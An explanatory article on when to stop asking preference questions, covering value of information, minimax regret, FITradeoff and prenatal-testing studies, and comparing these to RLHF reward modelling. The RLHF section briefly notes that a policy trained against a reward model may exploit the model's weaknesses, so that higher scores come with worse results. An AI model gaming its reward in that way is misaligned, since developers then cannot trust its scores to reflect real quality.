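# When to stop asking: value-of-information stopping rules for preference questions and human feedback

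## The problem: choosing for someone whose preferences are partly known

Preference elicitation means asking a person about their preferences in order to choose something for them, such as a medical test, a car, a supplier, or an ordering policy for a hospital's blood bank. The things to choose from are the options, and the person whose preferences count is the user. The interviewer needs a stopping rule to decide, after each answer, whether to ask another question or choose an option.

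Such rules come from decision analysis, the field that applies probability and utility theory to practical choices. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" defined the value of learning something before deciding as the improvement one expects it to bring to the decision. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* became the standard account of how to measure preferences when options differ in several respects. The manuscript had circulated at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria as Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) combined the two ideas in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, treating a user's utilities as uncertain quantities and ranking the possible questions by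 Howard's measure.

Developers of language models now face a decision that looks similar. They train models on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better, and have to decide how many judgements are enough.

### Why stop before knowing everything

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the user likes more, so the best option is the one with the highest expected number. An analyst who knew the whole function could compute the best option, but the hard part is getting the function from a person. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, split decision analysis into structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the preferences and evaluating the options, and he called quantifying the preferences the weakest link. One property he wanted in a utility function was that it should need as few questions as possible.

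The questions are tiring and people answer them badly. According to Chajewska and colleagues, people need training before they can answer, and a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers afterwards. The researchers studied prenatal testing, where a woman chooses one of two tests, each with a risk of miscarriage, or no test. Five attributes, including the type of test, the condition of the fetus and the chance of a later pregnancy, combine into 108 outcomes, and more than 70 remain after removing the impossible and very unlikely ones. Clinicians had often avoided the interview by using one utility function for everybody, which led them to recommend testing for all women over 35. That recommendation ignores how differently women feel about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, and those feelings considerably affected which choice was best.

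A long interview would also be mostly wasted. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) argues that in many if not most cases, a very partial picture of the utility function is enough to find the best option or one close to it. Nobody needs to know how a user feels about outcomes that cannot happen, or how they would rank options that another option already beats. The effort of improving on a nearly best option may also outweigh the gain. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* therefore treats choosing what to ask as a decision problem, weighing the user's time and effort against the quality of the final choice.

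The prenatal data suggest that an interview can be short. Chajewska and colleagues used the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. They estimated the spread of preferences from four fifths of the women and tested their method on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups. The method needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two stopping thresholds, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one. Some women needed 16. The sample is small, and the answers came from recorded utility functions, so the test did not account for fatigue or changes of mind. Still, the problem had 108 outcomes, so the method saved many questions.

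Continuing to ask can also do harm. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) pointed out in *Preference Programming* that people who have to state their preferences more precisely than they feel able to may come to distrust the result.

### Options, attributes and weights

An attribute is a way in which options differ. For his doctoral research, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Her options were ordering policies, which had two attributes: the percentage of requested blood that the hospital could not supply, and the percentage of blood that passed its legal lifetime of 21 days unused. Ordering more blood reduces shortages but increases waste, so choosing a policy requires knowing how the nurse trades one against the other.

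The simplest way to write down such a trade is the additive model. In the notation of Salo and Hämäläinen, each option *x* gets a score *v*ᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1 on each attribute, each attribute gets a weight *w*ᵢ, the weights sum to one, and the value of the option is

V(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*).

In a lecture example from Boutilier (2014), *2534 Lecture 3*, a car buyer's weights are 0.2 for colour, 0.3 for doors and 0.5 for power. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7, so it is worth 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85. The weights depend on the ranges on offer. A weight of 0.5 on power means that going from the weakest engine in the list (150 horsepower) to the strongest (350) accounts for half of the difference in value between the worst car and the best, and is not a general measure of how much the buyer cares about power.

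The additive form assumes something about the user that may not hold. Keeney gives conditions under which a utility function over three or more attributes is either additive or multiplicative. They combine preferential independence (trade-offs between a pair of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others) with utility independence (preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the levels of the rest). The function is additive if the scaling constants sum to one. A buyer who prefers red to blue on a two-door car but blue to red on a four-door car violates these conditions, so no set of additive weights can reproduce those preferences, however many questions the buyer answers.

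Regret is the value of the option that is best for the user minus the value of the option the analyst chose, both measured by the user's true preferences. An analyst who does not know those preferences cannot compute the regret of a recommendation, but can compute its maximum or average over the preferences that are still possible.

### Two kinds of question

The classical question is the standard gamble, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on utility in the 1940s. The analyst assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The user chooses between getting outcome *x* for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. The utility of *x* is the value of *p* at which the user has no preference between the two.

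Chajewska and colleagues describe a typical medical version. A patient imagines living with a condition that limits what they can do, and a pill that cures it with probability *p* and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer asks whether they would take the pill, and repeats the question with different values of *p* until the answer changes. Research they cite found that the final number depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the values. Answers are also least reliable near the point of indifference, where the procedure ends.

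An easier form of the question avoids the search. The analyst picks one value of *p*, asks for a yes or no, and learns only whether the utility of *x* is above or below that value. Boutilier and colleagues call this a bound query.

In a pairwise comparison, the person says which of two options they prefer, without considering probabilities. This question is easier to answer but gives less information. In the additive model, a preference for *x* over *y* means that *x* has the larger weighted sum, which rules out only some combinations of weights.

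### Three options and one unknown weight

Consider a choice among three options, each with two attributes. The user puts weight *w* on attribute 1 and 1 − *w* on attribute 2, and *w* is the only thing the analyst does not know about the user.

| Option | Score on attribute 1 | Score on attribute 2 | Value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7*w* | *w* is above 4/7 (about 0.571) |
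| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | *w* is between 0.375 and 4/7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8*w* | *w* is below 0.375 |

The boundaries are the points where two options are worth the same. B and C tie where 0.9 − 0.8*w* = 0.6, and A and B tie where 0.2 + 0.7*w* = 0.6.

Suppose the analyst initially considers every *w* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average weight is then 0.5, and the options have expected values of 0.55 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C. The analyst would therefore recommend B before asking any questions, even though B is the best option for only about 20% of the possible weights, against 43% for A and 37.5% for C. B has the highest expected value because it is never very bad. Its regret is at most 0.3, while the regret from choosing A can reach 0.7 (at *w* = 0) and from choosing C 0.8 (at *w* = 1). For a user with *w* = 0.8, A is worth 0.76, so recommending B would carry a regret of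 0.16.

If the user answers that they prefer A to B, then *w* is above 4/7 and A is the best option, whether *w* is 0.6 or 0.9. Asking them to compare A with C would leave B possible whichever way they answer, because A and C tie at *w* = 7/15 (about 0.467), which is inside the range where B is best.

A standard gamble can measure *w* directly. The analyst asks the user to choose between an option with the top score on attribute 1 and the bottom score on attribute 2, which has value *w*, and a gamble with probability *p* of the top score on both attributes and probability 1 − *p* of the bottom score on both. If the scores are utilities, the user is indifferent when *p* = *w*. Varying *p* until the user is indifferent might show that *w* is 0.83, but a single yes-or-no question at *p* = 4/7 would have been enough to choose A.

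### How feedback trains an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to the question of whether basic preference signals alone could guide a system through hard problems. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. After a language model's initial training on text, developers now use RLHF along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

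A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good responses that people have written. Next they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a score. Finally they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

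The data are comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. In one pair from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements, a person asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

To get from choices to scores, developers need a response model, an assumed link between what people prefer and what they answer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward of response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

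P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the better response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. The developers then look for the reward function that makes people's actual choices most probable.

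*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for inferring what consumers value from what they choose. The simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe also closely resembles the additive model. Its reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, and fitting it means estimating the weights, which need not sum to one. The example above had a single unknown *w*, but the language model LLaMA 7B supplies 4,096 features, each with its own weight, and GPT-3 supplies 12,288. In practice, developers usually train the underlying network along with the weights.

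The optimisation stage is where the choosing happens. A policy is a rule for acting in every situation, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to possible responses. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, typically the model from the first stage. The number τ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Developers can also set a fixed limit on the movement, called a divergence budget.

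### Enough questions and enough feedback

In both procedures, someone whose preferences can't be observed directly answers questions, and somebody else picks an option based on the answers. Is deciding when there is enough feedback therefore the same kind of judgement as deciding when enough questions have been asked?

This judgement is harder in RLHF than in the example with A, B and C. The example has only three options, so anyone can check whether an answer would change which is best. In RLHF, the options are all the policies that training could reach, and no one can list them. The user in the example never makes a mistake, whereas Bradley–Terry assumes that people sometimes pick the worse response. RLHF also uses choices from many people with different tastes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that a reward model fitted to these choices can act as a hidden social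 welfare function, a way of weighing people's preferences against each other that nobody chose on purpose.

How the answers will be used also matters. Unlike a single choice of B over A based on an estimate of *w*, training a policy against a reward model searches for whatever the model scores highly, including its mistakes. Past some point, higher scores can go with worse results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that performance depends jointly on the number of comparisons and the divergence budget. If that is right, a developer cannot say how many comparisons are enough without also saying how far training may move the policy.

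## Stopping when no possible answer could change the choice

In the additive model, each answer rules out some of the weights a user could have. If the user prefers option *x* to option *y*, the weights must satisfy

*w*₁(*v*₁(*x*) − *v*₁(*y*)) + … + *w*ₙ(*v*ₙ(*x*) − *v*ₙ(*y*)) ≥ 0,

and the analyst can discard all weights that do not. In the example with A, B and C, where *w* is the only unknown, an answer cuts a piece off the line from 0 to 1. With three attributes the possible weights form a triangle, and an answer cuts it along a straight line.

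The strictest stopping rule is to ask until one option is best under every set of weights consistent with the user's answers. If those answers are correct and the additive model fits the user, no further answer could change the choice.

### Dominance and potential optimality

One option dominates another if it is worth at least as much for every remaining weight. Salo and Hämäläinen note that further answers cannot undo this, because they only remove weights. The analyst can therefore drop a dominated option permanently.

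To test whether *x* dominates *y*, the analyst looks for the weights at which *x* compares worst with *y*. That means minimising

*w*₁(*v*₁(*x*) − *v*₁(*y*)) + … + *w*ₙ(*v*ₙ(*x*) − *v*ₙ(*y*))

over all weights that are non-negative, sum to one and fit the earlier answers. This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear, and standard software solves it quickly. If the minimum is zero or more, *x* dominates *y*.

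Suppose the user has said that *w* is at least 0.5. The value of A minus the value of C is 1.5*w* − 0.7, which has a minimum of 0.05 at *w* = 0.5, so A dominates C. The value of A minus the value of B is 0.7*w* − 0.4, which is −0.05 at *w* = 0.5, so A does not dominate B.

Dropping dominated options can still leave some that will never be best. For example, a list might contain only A, C and a new option D, which scores 0.5 on both attributes. D is better than A when *w* is small and better than C when *w* is large, so neither dominates it. But D is never the best option, because it is always worth 0.5 and the better of A and C is always worth at least 0.527.

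An option is potentially optimal if, for at least one remaining set of weights, no other option is worth more. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) calls such options "possibly optimal" and also tests for them with a linear programme. This programme looks for any set of weights that fits the answers and makes *x* worth at least as much as every other option, so it has nothing to minimise. If there is no such set, the analyst can drop *x*. Checking the whole list takes one programme per option.

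The interview can end when only one option is potentially optimal. If *w* is at least 4/7, A is best, but B ties with it at exactly 4/7 and so is still potentially optimal. For such cases, Escamocher and colleagues suggest stopping once some option is best for every weight under consideration, even if another option ties with it at some of those weights.

### FITradeoff

The traditional way to find attribute weights is the tradeoff procedure from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book. With *N* attributes, the user has to state at least *N* − 1 exact points of indifference, and experiments have found that people often answer inconsistently. *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models* (De Almeida, Almeida and colleagues, 2016) proposes FITradeoff (Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff), a version in which the user only says which of two things they prefer, and the questions stop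 once no further answer could change the choice.

The user first ranks the weights from largest to smallest, taking into account the range of each attribute. The software then asks the user to choose between pairs of made-up options. One has an intermediate level of the top-ranked attribute, with a score of *s*, and the worst level of everything else, so it is worth *s* × *w*₁. The other has the best level of the next attribute and the worst level of everything else, so it is worth *w*₂. The user's choice shows which of these numbers is larger. Similar questions compare the second attribute with the third, and so on down the ranking. After each answer, the software repeats the test for potential optimality. The interview ends when one option remains or when the user cannot say any more.

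In the example, ranking attribute 1 above attribute 2 means that *w* is at least 0.5, which eliminates C. The software could then ask whether the user would rather have a score of 0.75 on attribute 1 and nothing on attribute 2, or nothing on attribute 1 and the top score on attribute 2. If the user prefers the 0.75, then 0.75*w* is at least 1 − *w*, so *w* is at least 4/7 and A is best. The opposite answer would make B best. Either answer settles the choice, so the interview can end before the analyst knows the exact value of *w*.

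De Almeida and colleagues illustrated the method on two published supplier-selection problems, and Frej, Roselli and colleagues (2017) applied it to another in *A Multicriteria Decision Model for Supplier Selection in a Food Industry*. The best evidence on how many questions the method saves is a simulation study, *Evaluation of Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff Method Based on Numerical Simulation Experiments*, of 14.4 million random problems with 3 to 15 attributes and 5 to 70 options. Ranking the weights alone settled 5% of the problems. It left at most five options in 81% and at most eight in 97%.

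The table shows how often the simulated interviews ended within each of two limits. The lower limit, *N* − 1, is the minimum number of indifference points in the traditional procedure. The higher limit, 3(*N* − 1), is more realistic because it allows for two easier preference questions before the user states each point.

| Attributes | Limits (questions) | Ended within each limit, largest weight 1.5 times the smallest | Ended within each limit, largest weight 4 times the smallest |
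|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 6 | 71% and 92% | 35% and 75% |
| 5 | 4 and 12 | 63% and 88% | 31% and 75% |
| 7 | 6 and 18 | 59% and 84% | 24% and 71% |
| 10 | 9 and 27 | 58% and 79% | 16% and 67% |
| 15 | 14 and 42 | 52% and 71% | 10% and 49% |

The method usually saves questions, and the questions are easier, but some interviews are long. In the problems with 5 attributes, 20 options and unequal weights, 18 questions were enough in 90% of cases and 27 were enough in 98%. The number of options made little difference. With five attributes, going from 30 options to 70 lowered the share of interviews that ended within 12 questions by only 1 to 3 percentage points, because most of the added options were never in contention. The number of options might matter more if someone had already removed the poor ones from the list.

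### Accepting a small loss

A user may not want to answer 27 questions to separate two options that are almost equally good. The analyst can relax the rule by stopping when the worst possible regret is small enough. Boutilier and colleagues define the quantity to check in three stages. In the notation of the additive model, with *W* for the set of weights that fit the answers so far:

1. The pairwise regret of choosing *x* instead of *y* is the largest value of V(*y*) − V(*x*) for any weights in *W*.
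2. The maximum regret of *x* is its largest pairwise regret against any option on the list.
3. The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret of any option, and the analyst recommends the option that has it.

Each pairwise regret is another linear programme, so a list of *m* options requires *m*(*m* − 1) of them. When the options are policies, listing every pair is infeasible, so the calculation needs other methods. After each answer, the analyst recalculates the minimax regret and stops if it is below a tolerance τ. A minimax regret of zero means that the recommended option is best for every remaining weight, so the strictest rule is the case where the analyst accepts no loss.

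The tolerance makes sense only if the size of a difference in value is meaningful. Boutilier and colleagues point out that an analyst who knows only that another option might be better cannot tell whether more questions are worthwhile. If the utilities are amounts of money the user would pay, the tolerance is the amount the user can afford to lose through a poor choice.

In the example, B starts with the smallest maximum regret, and the next table shows what happens as the user answers.

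| What the analyst knows | Maximum regret of A | Maximum regret of B | Maximum regret of C | Recommended option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | B |
| *w* is at least 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 | A |
| *w* is at least 4/7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | A |

If the answer to "is *w* at least 0.5?" is yes, B could still be better than A, because at *w* = 0.5 A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 0.6. If the answer to "is *w* at least 4/7?" is yes, no remaining weight makes B better than A, so A must be best.

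If the user had answered "no" to the first question, the analyst would have recommended C, with a maximum regret of 0.1. So with a tolerance of 0.12, one question is enough whichever way the user answers, while proving that the choice is optimal takes two. But stopping early may lead to a slightly worse choice. A user with *w* = 0.55 would get A, worth 0.585, instead of B, worth 0.6.

### How many questions it takes

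Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, tested the approach on simulated users. In one problem, software had to place a low, medium or high bid in each of three auctions, which gives 27 options. It did not know the user's utilities, from 0 to 1, for the eight combinations of goods the bids could win. The software asked yes-or-no standard gamble questions, each time choosing the one with the largest expected reduction in minimax regret.

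Averaged over 40 simulated users, the minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 by 40. The users' true regret, which the software could not see, was below 0.1 after only five questions and close to zero within 20. Much of the interview therefore went into proving that an already good choice was good.

Wang and Boutilier also tried a more cautious way of choosing questions, which rates each question by its less helpful answer. In every run it stopped after at most five questions, because every remaining question had one possible answer that would not reduce the minimax regret. The average minimax regret was then still 0.8 and the true regret was 0.3. Stopping there was premature, since further answers would have improved the choice. An analyst should therefore not stop just because no single question is certain to help. This cannot happen when questions are rated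 by expected reduction, since Wang and Boutilier proved that some question has a positive expected reduction whenever the minimax regret is above zero.

Boutilier and colleagues studied larger problems, where the options are all the feasible combinations of a product's features, too many for the software to check one by one. Their car-rental problem had 150 unknown utility values. The minimax regret started at about 18% of the value of the best option, fell below 2% after 80 bound queries and was almost zero within 160. In a real-estate problem, it fell from 40% to below 5% in about 120 queries. These figures are averages over 45 simulated users who never made a mistake. The researchers say that 160 queries may be too many for an ordinary purchase, but they consider the number reasonable when the stakes are high.

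The choice of questions also mattered a great deal. A simple strategy is to ask whether the utility value with the widest range of possibilities lies above the midpoint of that range. With *n* unknown values, this reduces the minimax regret to ε or less after *n* log₂(*m*/ε) questions, where *m* is an initial upper limit on the regret that the analyst calculates from the ranges. For 150 unknown values, reducing that limit to a ninth takes about 475 questions, many of them wasted on combinations that no product offers.

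The strategy that did best considers only the option the analyst would currently recommend and the option that would cause the most regret if that recommendation were wrong. It asks about whichever of their utility values is least certain. Boutilier and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, a version in which the user compares the two options directly. In the example with A, B and C, that means comparing B with A or with C, since each could be better than B by 0.3. This rule of thumb does not always find the best question. If the user prefers B, the minimax regret is still about 0.16 after the comparison with A and about 0.14 after the one with C. Comparing A with C would reduce it to about 0.07 whichever way the user answered.

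### Strengths and weaknesses

These rules are attractive mainly because the analyst does not have to say how likely each set of preferences is. Boutilier and colleagues argue that such probabilities are hard to specify for a wide range of users and hard to compute with, whereas upper and lower bounds are much easier to get. Wang and Boutilier assumed probabilities for the answers when choosing questions, but if those probabilities are wrong, the limit on regret still holds and the user only has to answer more questions.

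Some users also want a firm limit on their possible loss. According to Boutilier and colleagues, clients who used automated elicitation in procurement objected to the possibility of missing savings, even when it was unlikely. An option that is nearly the best on average can still turn out badly for a particular person. The limit is useful even to an analyst who prefers averages, because an option's expected loss cannot exceed its maximum regret.

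The strictest rule can require many questions when two options are nearly tied. If a user has *w* = 0.57, just below the point where A and B tie, an analyst who always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range needs seven questions to prove that B is best. B is worth 0.6 to this user and A is worth 0.599, so the last six questions gain almost nothing. Asking about 4/7 and then about 0.375 would prove it in two questions, but people's answers are least reliable near indifference, so the question about 4/7 is the one this user is most likely to get wrong. In larger problems, the rule may never allow the analyst to stop. Boutilier and colleagues show that with some utility functions, no finite number of bound queries brings the minimax regret to zero. Stopping once the minimax regret is within a set tolerance avoids most of these extra questions.

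Wrong answers are a more serious problem, and a tolerance does not help with them. As Escamocher and colleagues explain, one wrong answer can exclude the user's true weights, and the recommendation may then be very poor. Suppose a user with *w* = 0.3 says by mistake that *w* is at least 0.5. The analyst recommends A and reports a regret of at most 0.05, but the true regret is 0.25, because C is worth 0.66 to this user and A only 0.41. If the analyst then asks whether *w* is at least 4/7, the user correctly says no, and the analyst concludes that B is certainly best, although C is still better than B by 0.06.

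The analyst could not detect the mistake from this interview, because the two answers are consistent with each other. This is a side effect of efficient questioning. The strategies of Boutilier and colleagues never ask a question to which the user could give an inconsistent answer, so no later answer can expose an earlier error. Analysts have ways of repairing contradictions, but these don't help when no contradiction appears. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the interview. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, only 28% of twelve-question interviews contain no mistakes. Not every mistake changes the recommendation, but a proof that depends on twelve correct answers gives much less assurance than it seems to.

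Another oddity of minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the existing options it recommends. Salo and Hämäläinen demonstrate this with two attributes and no information about the weights. Option P scores 0.4 and 0.6, and option Q scores 0.6 and 0.3. The maximum regret is 0.2 for P and 0.3 for Q, so the analyst recommends P. Then someone adds option R, which scores 0.8 and 0.1. If only attribute 1 matters, R is better than P by 0.4, so P's maximum regret rises to 0.4. Q's stays at 0.3, and R's is 0.5. The analyst now recommends Q, although nothing about P, Q or the user has changed.

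This is called a rank reversal, and it can also change when the interview ends. With a tolerance of 0.25, the analyst would have stopped before R arrived but would have to continue afterward. Salo and Hämäläinen conclude that anyone who finds rank reversals unacceptable should not choose options by minimax regret, but can still use it to decide whether to ask more questions. The recommendation could then come from a rule that scores each option separately, for example by its value at weights near the middle of the remaining range. The analyst would then compare the tolerance with the maximum regret of the recommended option, which may be higher than the minimax regret.

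A proof that one option is best does not have this problem. If A is best for every remaining weight, a new option can displace A only if it is worth more than A for some of those weights.

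## Stopping when the next answer is worth less than it costs

An analyst who can say how likely each weight is can decide when to end the interview by comparing how much the next answer would gain on average with the burden on the user of giving it. The analyst does not have to prove first that an option is best, or nearly best.

### The value of a question

An analyst who had to choose now would take the option with the highest expected value. After hearing an answer, the analyst updates the probabilities and may choose differently. The value of a question *q* is the average improvement:

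value of *q* = Σᵣ P(*r*) × maxₓ E[V(*x*) | *r*] − maxₓ E[V(*x*)].

Here P(*r*) is the probability of hearing answer *r*, and E[V(*x*) | *r*] is the expected value of option *x* after the analyst hears *r*. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) call the first term the posterior expected utility and point out that the difference can help decide when to stop asking as well as what to ask.

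If every *w* from 0 to 1 is equally likely in the example with A, B and C, B is the best choice before any questions, with an expected value of 0.6. The analyst asks whether *w* is at least 0.5. If the user says yes, the average weight rises to 0.75 and A has the highest expected value, 0.725. If the user says no, the average falls to 0.25 and C has the highest, 0.7. Each answer has a probability of one half, so the expected value after asking is 0.7125. The question is worth the gain over 0.6, which is 0.1125.

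The same number comes from looking at the changes of mind. Call the current choice *x*\*. Its expected value now is the average of its expected values after each answer, so the formula becomes

value of *q* = Σᵣ P(*r*) × (maxₓ E[V(*x*) | *r*] − E[V(*x*\*) | *r*]).

Each bracket is the gain from switching away from *x*\* after hearing *r*. It is never negative, and it is zero if *x*\* is still the best choice. In the example, switching from B to A gains 0.125 and switching from B to C gains 0.1, which average to 0.1125. If no answer would make the analyst switch, the question has no value. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses the same calculation for AI assistants and subtracts the burden on the user, so the net value of a question that can't change the choice is at most zero.

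A question can reveal a lot about the user and still be worthless, because no answer would change the choice. Suppose the user has said that *w* is at least 0.5, and the analyst asks whether it is at least 0.75. The answer halves the remaining range, which is the most a yes-or-no question can be expected to do. But the average weight will be either 0.625 or 0.875, and A has the highest expected value in both cases. An analyst who chose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, would still ask this one.

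### Expected loss as a stopping test

The value of perfect information is the value of a question that reveals *w* exactly. With that answer, the analyst could pick the best option for each user, which in the example is worth 0.7205 on average. Without it, everyone gets B, worth 0.6, so the value of perfect information is 0.1205.

This is also B's expected loss, because averaging B's regret over all users gives the same subtraction. The total gain from all further questions therefore can't exceed the expected loss of the option the analyst would choose now.

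| What the analyst knows | Best choice | Its expected value | Expected value with perfect information | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 0.6 | 0.7205 | 0.1205 |
| *w* is at least 0.5 | A | 0.725 | 0.7286 | 0.0036 |
| *w* is below 0.5 | C | 0.7 | 0.7125 | 0.0125 |

Suppose the burden of answering each question is 0.01, measured on the same scale as the options. The first question is worth 0.1125, so the analyst asks it. After a "yes", further questions are worth at most 0.0036, which is less than the burden of answering one, so the analyst chooses A. After a "no", they are worth at most 0.0125. Asking whether *w* is at least 0.375 gains all of that by showing whether B or C is better, so the analyst asks this question and then stops.

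This interview takes 1.5 questions on average and gains 0.1038 after costs. Always continuing until the best option is proven takes two questions and gains 0.1005. The saving is small because the proof takes so few questions here.

Under the rule based on maximum regret, an analyst with a tolerance of 0.01 would have to keep asking after the "yes", because A's maximum regret is still 0.05. But A is the wrong choice only if *w* is below 4/7, which now has a one-in-seven probability, and the regret in those cases averages 0.025. The user with *w* = 0.57, who needed seven questions for a proof, gets A after one question and loses 0.001.

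Stopping is safe when the expected loss is less than the cost of the least costly question, provided that the probabilities are right. A larger expected loss doesn't show that more questions are worthwhile, because it might take a great many to eliminate it. Most methods therefore use a myopic rule, under which they evaluate each question separately and stop when none is worth its cost.

### The prenatal-testing interviews

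Chajewska and colleagues combined the two ideas, using the value of information to choose questions and the expected loss to decide when to stop. In their problem, an option is a strategy that says which test to take and whether to end the pregnancy after each possible result. They start from a probability distribution over women's utilities, estimated from earlier patients, and their program repeats four steps:

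1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility. This requires only the average utility of each outcome, because a strategy's expected utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes' utilities.
2. It estimates the expected loss of that strategy by drawing many utility functions at random from the current distribution, finding the best strategy for each and averaging the shortfalls. If the result is below a threshold, the interview ends.
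3. Otherwise, it asks the standard gamble question with the highest value of information.
4. It updates the distribution with the woman's answer.

The program often asks its next question about a different outcome, whereas a traditional interviewer stays with one outcome until finding the point of indifference.

Step 3 has infinitely many possible questions, because the probability in the gamble can take any value. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, when the utilities are independent, the most valuable question about an outcome is always at a point where two strategies tie. In the three-option example, the ties are at 0.375, 7/15 and 4/7, and questions there are worth 0.1070, 0.1133 and 0.1051 respectively. The best single question is therefore the one at 7/15, which asks the user to compare A with C, even though the answer can never prove which option is best.

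Checking every comparison is impractical for a shop with millions of products. Vendrov and colleagues describe a shortcut by Viappiani and Boutilier in which the analyst starts with any pair of options, works out which option to recommend after each answer, and asks about those two instead. If users answer without error, the new question is worth at least as much as the original. Starting from A and B, the analyst would recommend A to users who prefer A and C to users who prefer B, so the new question compares A with C.

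Chajewska and colleagues set the stricter of their two thresholds at 0.02 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The ranges in the table cover mothers of different ages.

| Threshold | Average number of questions | Average actual loss | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The program usually predicted a higher loss than actually occurred, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than too few. That is reassuring, but the researchers treated a woman's utilities for different outcomes as independent, because the sample was too small to estimate their correlations, and used the same utility functions for every age.

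The threshold limits only the average loss, so individual losses can exceed it even when the program works correctly. With the stricter threshold, at least one woman's loss was more than four times the threshold.

An analyst who worries about such cases can limit the probability of a large loss instead. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) recommends stopping when a bound on the chance of losing more than 5% falls to 10%, or when the number of questions reaches a fixed maximum. In simulations with 11 options, the method used an average of 14 comparisons after the initial ones. The bound ended 68% of the interviews, and only 0.4% of those led to a loss of more than 5%. The other 32% reached the maximum, a share that rose to 49% when the answers were noisier.

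Chajewska and colleagues also measured how far each gamble was from the woman's point of indifference, where answers are hardest to give. The average distance was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third. Early questions are therefore both easier and more valuable than later ones. The researchers suggest including each question's mental effort in the calculation, but their experiments used only the fixed threshold.

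### Questions that pay only in combination

Boutilier objected that a myopic rule can stop too early because it ignores the questions that could follow. His example has seven outcomes, the first six arranged in a ring. Two neighbouring outcomes in the ring have utilities between 0.9 and 1 for the user, and the other four have utilities between 0 and 0.1, but the analyst does not know which two the user likes. The seventh outcome is a safe alternative with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8. The analyst can choose the safe outcome or any of six gambles, each a 50/50 chance between two neighbours in the ring.

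The safe outcome has an expected utility of 0.75. A gamble chosen without asking anything has only 0.35, because it probably misses the favoured pair. Suppose the analyst asks about the fourth outcome and learns that the user likes it. The pair is then either the third and fourth or the fourth and fifth, and the better gambles are worth 0.725, still less than 0.75. If the user does not like it, the gambles are worth even less. Neither answer changes the choice, so the question has no value. The same is true of every other single question, so under the myopic rule the analyst asks nothing and chooses the safe outcome.

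But if the user likes the fourth outcome, a second question would identify the right gamble, which is worth 0.95. If answers are reliable, two or three questions always identify the pair. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, the analyst would give up about 0.05 on average to gain 0.2. The myopic rule stops too early, before asking the first question.

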